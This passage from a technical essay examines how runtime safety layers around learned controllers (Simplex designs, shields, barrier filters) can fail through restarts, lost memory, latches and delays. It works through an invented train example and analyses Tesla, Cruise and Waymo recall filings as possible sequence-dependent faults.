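The check can go wrong because sensors rarely measure the whole state. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, use a standard estimator, which carries its estimate *x̂* from one cycle to the next:

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = *A* *x̂*ₖ + *B* *u*ₖ + *L* (*y*ₖ − *C* *x̂*ₖ)

The first two terms predict the next state from the old estimate and the command *u*. The last term corrects the prediction by comparing the measurement *y* with the expected one. A wrong initial estimate may take many cycles to fade, so two systems in the same true state can have different estimates. The same check can then pass in one system and fail in the other.

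Some safety rules depend on past events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Up to two litres flow in per second, so opening the valve may add six litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield must also track when the valve last moved. If the shield restarts in its initial state a second after the valve has opened, it may let the valve close too early, though the only harm here would be a little extra wear.

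Handing control back requires memory too. The traditional Simplex design left the backup in control for good after a switch. Phan and colleagues added reverse switching, which returns control to the neural network once it is safe to do so. Their decision module follows three rules:

- If the network is in control and its next command is dangerous, switch to the backup.
- If the backup is in control and the reverse-switching condition holds, switch to the network. The condition may be that a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future, or that the system is far enough from the switching boundary.
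- Otherwise, change nothing.

The third rule makes the module a latch. It starts with the network in control, so a restart could return control to the network even if the reverse-switching condition was never met.

The gap between the two switching conditions is a form of hysteresis, which stops the system from flipping back and forth at the boundary. According to Hobbs and colleagues, other layers wait for a fixed time, an operator's decision or a supervised computer reset. If a reset releases the layer, an accidental power cut may also release it, but without supervision.

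Some layers also store a plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision module that keeps the last sequence of backup commands that passed its checks, and follows it if a later check fails or takes too long. The safety theorem requires a safe sequence at the start. After a restart the module may not have one, and a sequence kept from before the outage would begin from where the vehicle was then. Following that old sequence would repeat the mistake of the "at B" latch at the railway point.

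Jäger and colleagues' decision module stores a flag for backup mode and the number of the backup controller that last passed the check. Their published algorithm doesn't give a starting value for either. If the first command after a start fails the check for every backup, the module has to switch to a backup whose number it has not yet stored. The algorithm also sends the learned controller's first command without checking it when control returns from a backup. That is probably harmless on this robot, which travels at most 7.5 centimetres in a cycle and returns to its main controller only near the path.

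Finally, safety layers have inhibits, which are signals that stop them from acting. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. If any of these inhibits stays on too long, the system will fail to act when it otherwise would have.

### A constructed example: restarting near the limit

The following case is invented. A learned controller drives a train towards a buffer at the end of the track. The brakes slow the train by 0.5 m/s every second, so the stopping distance in metres is simply the speed squared. The safety layer works like this:

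- It switches to a backup, which brakes, when the distance to the buffer is no more than the stopping distance plus 20 metres. It also sets a "fallback" flag.
- It clears the flag only when the train has stopped and the operator selects automatic mode.
- It calculates speed from distance readings. After a start it needs four seconds of readings, and until then it uses the initial value, zero.
- The brakes come on by themselves if the layer loses power, and stay on after a restart until the operator selects a mode.
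- The flag is off after a restart.

| Time | Event | Speed | Distance to buffer | True stopping distance | Layer's stopping distance | Fallback flag | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Layer trips | 12 m/s | 164 m | 144 m | 144 m | on | backup |
| 2 s | Power fails | 11 m/s | 141 m | 121 m | none | lost | nobody, brakes on |
| 6 s | Layer restarts | 9 m/s | 101 m | 81 m | 0 m | off | nobody, brakes on |
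| 8 s | Operator selects automatic | 8 m/s | 84 m | 64 m | 0 m | off | learned controller, accelerates |
| 10 s | Speed becomes available, layer trips | 9 m/s | 67 m | 81 m | 81 m | on | backup |

At 10 seconds the train needs 81 metres to stop but has only 67, so it hits the buffer at √(81 − 67) ≈ 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h.

Without the power cut, the layer would have refused the operator's selection at 8 seconds, with the train at the same place and speed, so the fault is sequence-dependent. Two ordinary tests would miss it. If the testers restart the layer while the train is stationary, zero is the correct speed. If they wait five seconds after the restart before selecting automatic mode, the layer has its readings and trips at once.

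Retaining the flag through the outage would not fix the fault. The layer clears the flag when the train has stopped, and because its speed value starts at zero, it registers the moving train as stopped. The operator's selection at 8 seconds would therefore clear the flag and lead to the same collision.

A restart rule that does work has three parts:

1. The layer always starts with the fallback flag on and the backup in control.
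2. It marks the speed as invalid until it has four seconds of new readings, and doesn't clear the flag while the speed is invalid.
3. It then clears the flag only if the train has stopped and the operator makes a new selection. A selection made earlier does not count.

With this rule, the selection at 8 seconds has no effect. At 10 seconds the speed becomes valid at 7 m/s, with 69 metres left and a stopping distance of 49 metres, so the backup keeps braking. The train stops at 24 seconds, 20 metres short of the buffer.

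Starting in fallback stops the train whenever the system restarts on the move, even when the track ahead is clear. It would also be wrong for some machines. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. A system that pulled the aircraft up after every restart could cause an accident during landing. With a pilot on board, it may be better for the system to restart without intervening and tell the pilot that the protection is not yet available.

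### When the monitor itself crashes

Although the restart causes the trouble in the example, Abdi and colleagues use restarts to recover from faults. In their design, a watchdog timer restarts the whole computer if a safety task doesn't finish on time, and the computer reloads its software from read-only memory. If this is quick enough, the controlled machine is unaffected.

The computer has to identify which tasks the restart interrupted. Each safety task therefore writes its completion time to memory that survives a power loss, and an external clock keeps running. After the restart, the computer reruns any task that has not finished since it was last due. Very little old information carries over, so little can be out of date. The safety controller in the main example also has no memory of its own to restore, because it calculates its command directly from the present state.

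Even so, the moment of the restart matters. One of their examples has three tasks on one processor, with the most frequent task taking priority:

| Task | Due every | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 units | 1 unit |
| 2 | 8 units | 2 units |
| 3 | 22 units | 4 units |

Without a restart, task 3 finishes at time 12. If the computer restarts just after time 7, task 3 has to begin again but still meets its deadline, finishing at time 15. A restart just before time 10 interrupts all three tasks, and task 3 misses its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time. A test team that tried only the earlier restart would conclude that the system tolerates restarts. Abdi and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case over every possible restart time.

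They also assume that faults don't alter sensor readings, that restarts are not too close together, and that running a completed task again is harmless. The last assumption holds for a task that recalculates a brake command, but it may fail for one that updates an estimator or adds to a counter, because the stored value would advance twice in one cycle.

Separate software does not guarantee that the monitor and the learned controller fail independently. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for a Simplex system has to examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, timing and memory. One question for the train example is whether the same power cut also restarts the learned controller and, if so, in what state.

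### Delay also requires memory

A layer that receives old information has to account for what has happened since. Cano Córdoba and colleagues show that with a delay of *δ* steps, a shield needs to store the last *δ* commands, whose effects it can't yet observe. A car that can accelerate, brake or coast has 3^*δ* possible lists of commands, so a delay of three steps gives 27 lists for every observed state. A shield that loses its list in a restart can't determine which of the 27 applies.

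They tested their shields in a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver and steps of half a second. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier, because the other car or the pedestrian might have moved closer since the last observation. They also switched on and off several times in one encounter, because they acted in advance against dangers that often did not occur. Computing the shield for two cars at a junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for a delay of three steps.

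Safety filters can compensate for delay in a similar way. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds a predictor, so that the filter checks the state the system is predicted to be in when the command takes effect. The prediction depends on commands already sent but not yet in effect, so the filter must store them.

### What differs from industrial logic

A PLC runs a fixed program in a regular cycle, while a safety layer's computing time can vary widely. Jäger and colleagues measured their decision module over 81,749 cycles and found that it took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, nearly 150 times as long. That still fits easily into a 50-millisecond cycle, but longer times may be possible than those measured, and they call for a formal timing analysis. Bansal and colleagues' layer requests a new action from the learned component before overriding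 it, so it must leave itself enough time to respond if the new action is late or unsafe.

The safety layer may also switch controllers much more often than a plant protection system that acts once in several years. Adhikary and Dey's design has several backup controllers that run at different rates to save processor time. Each is stable by itself, but changing from one rate to another can cause temporary instability, so their method permits only changes that they can prove safe.

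Tests on the delivery robot give some evidence that this matters in practice. The decision module was set to predict ten cycles ahead. When each of its two backup controllers was used alone, there were no violations in a combined 86 interventions. When the module could switch between them, the robot left its permitted path three times in 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. If all the interventions had been equally risky, the chance of all three violations falling among those 43 would have been about 3.5%. Jäger and colleagues found that the violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. The cause was probably a mismatch between the model and the robot, not a programming mistake, but testing each backup alone had not revealed it.

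Retraining is the biggest difference. Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of safety layers is that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This is true of a proof that covers every possible command, but not of tests or operating experience, because a retrained controller may produce sequences of commands that the old one never did. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer around controllers built on large general-purpose AI models. It also proposes that interface specifications, including limits on delay, have version numbers and change along with the model.

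Training with a safety layer can also make the controller more dependent on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), controllers trained with a shield broke the safety rules more often without it than controllers trained conventionally. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a pole. In one, a backup replaced dangerous commands and the network learned from the replacements. In the other, the network received a penalty for each dangerous command. The first network later produced a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, while the second produced none. A fault that briefly disables the safety layer would therefore be much more dangerous with the first network.

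Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control, so that the network doesn't repeat the mistake that caused the switch. If this were combined with a restart that reloads the original software, the restart would bring back the old network and its mistake unless the computer had saved the retrained version.

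## Have such faults occurred around learned controllers?

At least one such fault has occurred, in Tesla cars in 2021. Several incidents with robotaxis (driverless taxis) look similar, but the companies have not published enough to show whether they involved the same kind of fault. Most of the evidence comes from filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Many of these filings are recalls, which for software usually means a wireless update.

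An incident counts here only if a design fault was already present and the order or timing of events exposed it. It also matters whether the fault was in a learned part or in the conventional software around it, because better training would not fix the conventional software. Driving software combines the two, and companies seldom publish which parts are learned.

### Tesla cars that woke from standby

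Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to drivers who were trying out its Full Self-Driving beta. By the next morning, drivers were reporting warnings of collisions that were not about to happen, and sudden braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces these events to a sequence:

1. The parked car enters one of two standby modes, in which one of its two onboard chips sleeps to save power.
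2. The car wakes up, and the new software loses communication between the chips.
3. The neural networks that process video on the chip that was asleep run less regularly than they should.
4. When other vehicles are nearby, the networks sometimes give them a negative velocity.
5. The collision warning or the automatic emergency brake responds.

Tesla does not explain "negative", but it probably means that a vehicle ahead seems to be coming towards the car. Suppose two cars are driving 50 metres apart at 25 m/s, so the gap stays the same. If the software wrongly gives the car in front a velocity of −5 m/s, the gap appears to close at 30 m/s, with a collision 1.7 seconds away. Emergency braking would be the right response to that reading.

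The case closely matches the definition, since Tesla wrote that the error appears "under a certain sequence of events". Two identical cars in the same traffic could behave differently because one had just been in standby. The fault was in ordinary communication software, not in the training of the networks, but it caused a safety function to malfunction on the road. Unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision, although Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

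This fault stayed hidden for hours, compared with years for the one in the Boeing 777's motion sensor. The trigger here was probably more common, since people park their cars and drive off again every day. Tesla received 39 customer reports in two days, about one for every 300 of the 11,728 cars recalled. This is not a failure rate, because some drivers may not have reported a false alarm and some cars may never have used the standby modes.

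Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will by Sunday evening, and they began sending out a corrected version on Monday. In the meantime, Tesla either restored older software or switched off the warnings and emergency braking, which left those cars without that protection in a real emergency. The filing does not describe the tests that Tesla ran before the release. Tests that always began with both chips fully awake would have missed the fault.

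### A stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent:

| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
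|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips and sets off the traction control |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation makes the software command a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Two errors combined to cause the second movement. The collision software uses tracking data from just before an impact to work out where the car was hit. The pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact of this kind it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that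 lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to look for a stopping place.

The case only partly fits the definition. The history mattered because the stored classification still controlled the car almost two seconds later. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the same stationary car with the same person underneath would have stayed where it was. But the trigger was a bad measurement, not an unusual order of events. The current inputs also included evidence of the danger, because a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. A fresh check before the car moved might have prevented the second movement, even with the wrong classification in memory.

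Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) responds that engineers also have to look for functional insufficiencies, where the system works as its designers intended but the design is inadequate for the situation. Such an insufficiency is still a design fault in the sense used here, as in the Finnish nuclear designs, where the blocks worked exactly as their manuals described.

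The collision software belongs to the safety layer because it is meant to choose a safe response after an impact. Exponent describes the car's prediction system as a deep neural network, but much of the description of the collision software is redacted in the published version, so it is unclear whether any of that software was learned.

Another part of the safety layer limited the harm. Cruise's cars enter a "degraded state" when they have one or more latched failures, and entering that state ended the second movement. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

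Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting would sometimes leave a car blocking the road after a harmless bump, and Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged the designers to make the car clear the road quickly. Even so, a few seconds' delay seems worth accepting when the software has just detected a collision with something that may be a person.

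### Why a clean record would have meant little

After three weeks of simulations and a review of past driving, the company estimated how often the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the answer as once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random, once every *M* million miles on average, the chance of none in five million miles is:

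*P*(none) = e^(−5/*M*)

This gives 61% for *M* = 10 and 95% for *M* = 100, so a clean record was the most likely result even though the fault was there. By the 3/*N* rule, ruling out a rate of one in 10 million miles with 95% confidence would have taken about 30 million miles without such a collision.

The recalled software dated back to October 2021, so cars may have been driving with the fault for nearly two years. Cruise changed the collision software and reported that the car would have stayed still with the update.

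### An old rule and a new predictor

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, its software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the way. The rule predated the software release of 20 August 2025, but this behaviour first appeared with that release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. The new predictions triggered the rule at the wrong time.

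As with the Boeing 777, a change elsewhere in the software exposed an existing fault. At Waymo, the change was in the predictor, which was presumably learned, although the filing does not say so. The rule became dangerous without being edited, and an engineer who tested it against the old predictions would have found nothing wrong.

It is less certain that the order of events was essential. The car yielded and then treated its own waiting as an obstruction, but the positions of the car and the bus might have been enough to trigger the rule, whatever had happened earlier. Waymo does not report whether the length of the wait or any stored value played a part.

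NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. Waymo dates its first known case to the same day, but says its car slowed to 5 mph before driving on. If this was the same event, the two accounts differ on the detail that matters most here, whether the car stopped first.

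Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The behaviour was probably more frequent than that, because not every violation leads to a citation.

### After the fix

By 17 November 2025, Waymo had given all the affected cars software that put staying still for a school bus above keeping out of the way. Violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026:

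1. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students.
2. It sent a remote assistant the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The immediate cause was a human mistake, so this is not clearly a design fault. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus illegally. But a reviewer could reasonably ask why one wrong answer from the remote assistant was enough to release the car from a correct stop. The assistant had much the same power as an operator who clears a latch, and the car had no check that prevented a mistaken release.

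In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 fix had worked. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that most of the incidents happened after the fix. The fix may not have removed the original fault, or it may have removed one route to the violation and left others open. The Austin case suggests there was at least one other route, but we can't tell from one incident how many of the later violations happened that way.

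### The officer behind the traffic

Another Waymo recall, in November 2026, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of the officer. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car news site AutoSpies, gives more detail from the company's filing. On 8 May 2026, a car stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

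If this account is right, the trigger fits the definition very well. Two histories can end with the same view of the road:

| | No officer has been there | An officer has signalled the car to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Can the car detect an officer now? | No | No |
| Does the intersection look clear? | Yes | Yes |
| Correct action | Go | Wait |
| The car's action | Go | Go |

This car's software seems to have lost or ignored a value it still needed, as the Boeing unit did after its restart. The railway point's controller, by contrast, kept an old value.

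An obvious repair is a latch that records the officer's signal and holds the car until the officer waves it on. If the officer left without doing so, as sometimes happens, the car would stay at the intersection, much as the railway point stayed locked. A time limit would release the car, but the original fault would return if the limit were too short. Waymo finished its update on 6 November. Neither article explains how the update works or states whether the fault was in learned or conventional software.

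Software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer) have a similar gap between a permission check and the action that follows. For example, an agent might confirm that an account holds enough money for a payment, and another payment might then leave the account first. This is a good reason to repeat the check at the moment of the action, but it is not a recorded case of a sequence-dependent fault.

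### A blackout and a flooded road

In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but so many of them requested confirmation that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park so the cars could return to their depots in waves.

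Such a backlog grows quickly. To use invented numbers, if staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, 300 requests will be waiting after an hour. The next car in line will then wait half an hour for its answer.

This was mainly an overload, because no car had to go through a particular series of events. It still resembled a sequence-dependent fault in one way, because the queue acted as a memory and each car's wait depended on other cars' earlier requests. A test with a single car would get a quick answer every time. Waymo planned an update to let the cars cross dark intersections more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but if it does so by reducing requests, it also removes some human checks.

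Waymo's May 2026 recall is a clearer contrast. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road, but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have stayed hidden for four years. The filing describes no order or timing that triggers the fault, so a test with enough water on a fast enough road should reveal it, whatever the car did beforehand. Published accounts of Waymo's other recall in November 2026, over cars that entered closed freeway lanes, do not describe a triggering sequence either.

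### How strong is the evidence?

The cases differ in how well they fit the definition:

| Case | Hidden design fault? | Did order or timing trigger it? | Where did the fault lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, waking from standby | Yes | Yes | Communication software that the neural networks relied on |
| Waymo, hidden officer | Probably | Yes, if the secondary account is right | Not public |
| Cruise, movement after the impact | Yes | Partly | Collision software in the safety layer, and a map |
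| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | Yes | Possibly | A rule that relied on new predictions |
| Waymo, school bus in January 2026 | Not established | A wrong answer came after a correct stop | Remote assistance |
| Waymo, power cut | Too little capacity | Only through the backlog | Remote assistance |
| Waymo, flooded road | Yes | No | Not public |

One clear case shows that sequence-dependent faults can occur around learned components. The hidden officer case is probably a second, and the Cruise crash and the 2025 school bus cases are weaker evidence. We can't tell from these cases how common such faults are, because the cases come from three companies and became public only after something had visibly gone wrong.

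None of the cases involves a Simplex-style decision module that lost its memory in a restart and handed control back to a learned controller. The Tesla fault comes closest, since one chip had been asleep, but it caused unnecessary braking. The danger in the invented train example is therefore still a prediction based on how such layers work.

Tesla's case may also look clearest because Tesla explained it best. NHTSA's recall form has a section for the cause of the defect, and Tesla used it to describe the chips, the standby modes and the networks. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) marks the same section as not reported. Waymo left it blank in both its school-bus and flooded-road recalls, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. Fuller explanations might show that some of the doubtful cases were sequence-dependent and rule out others.

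### What public incident reports leave out

Exponent's analysis, the most detailed investigation, has large gaps. The published version blacks out much of the explanation of how the Cruise software interpreted the impact and chose its response. Exponent also relied on information from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving software. Koopman recommends assuming that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

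Sometimes a report leaves out part of the sequence. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within one day and again within ten days. According to Koopman, neither report mentioned that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian, and the video Cruise showed journalists ended at the impact. The 30-day report included the second movement. A researcher with only the first two reports would have classified the crash as a simple collision, unaware of the stop and restart.

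Less serious events may never be recorded. NHTSA opened its investigation of the school bus incidents on the basis of one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

To recognise a sequence-dependent fault, an investigator would need to know what the software had stored before the event, including the current mode, any latched failures, the time since the last restart or standby, and the commands that the safety layer had changed or blocked. The filings contain some of these details, but none contains them all. If Tesla's engineers had not connected the false braking with standby, the customer reports might have looked like ordinary neural network errors, and more training would not have fixed the fault.
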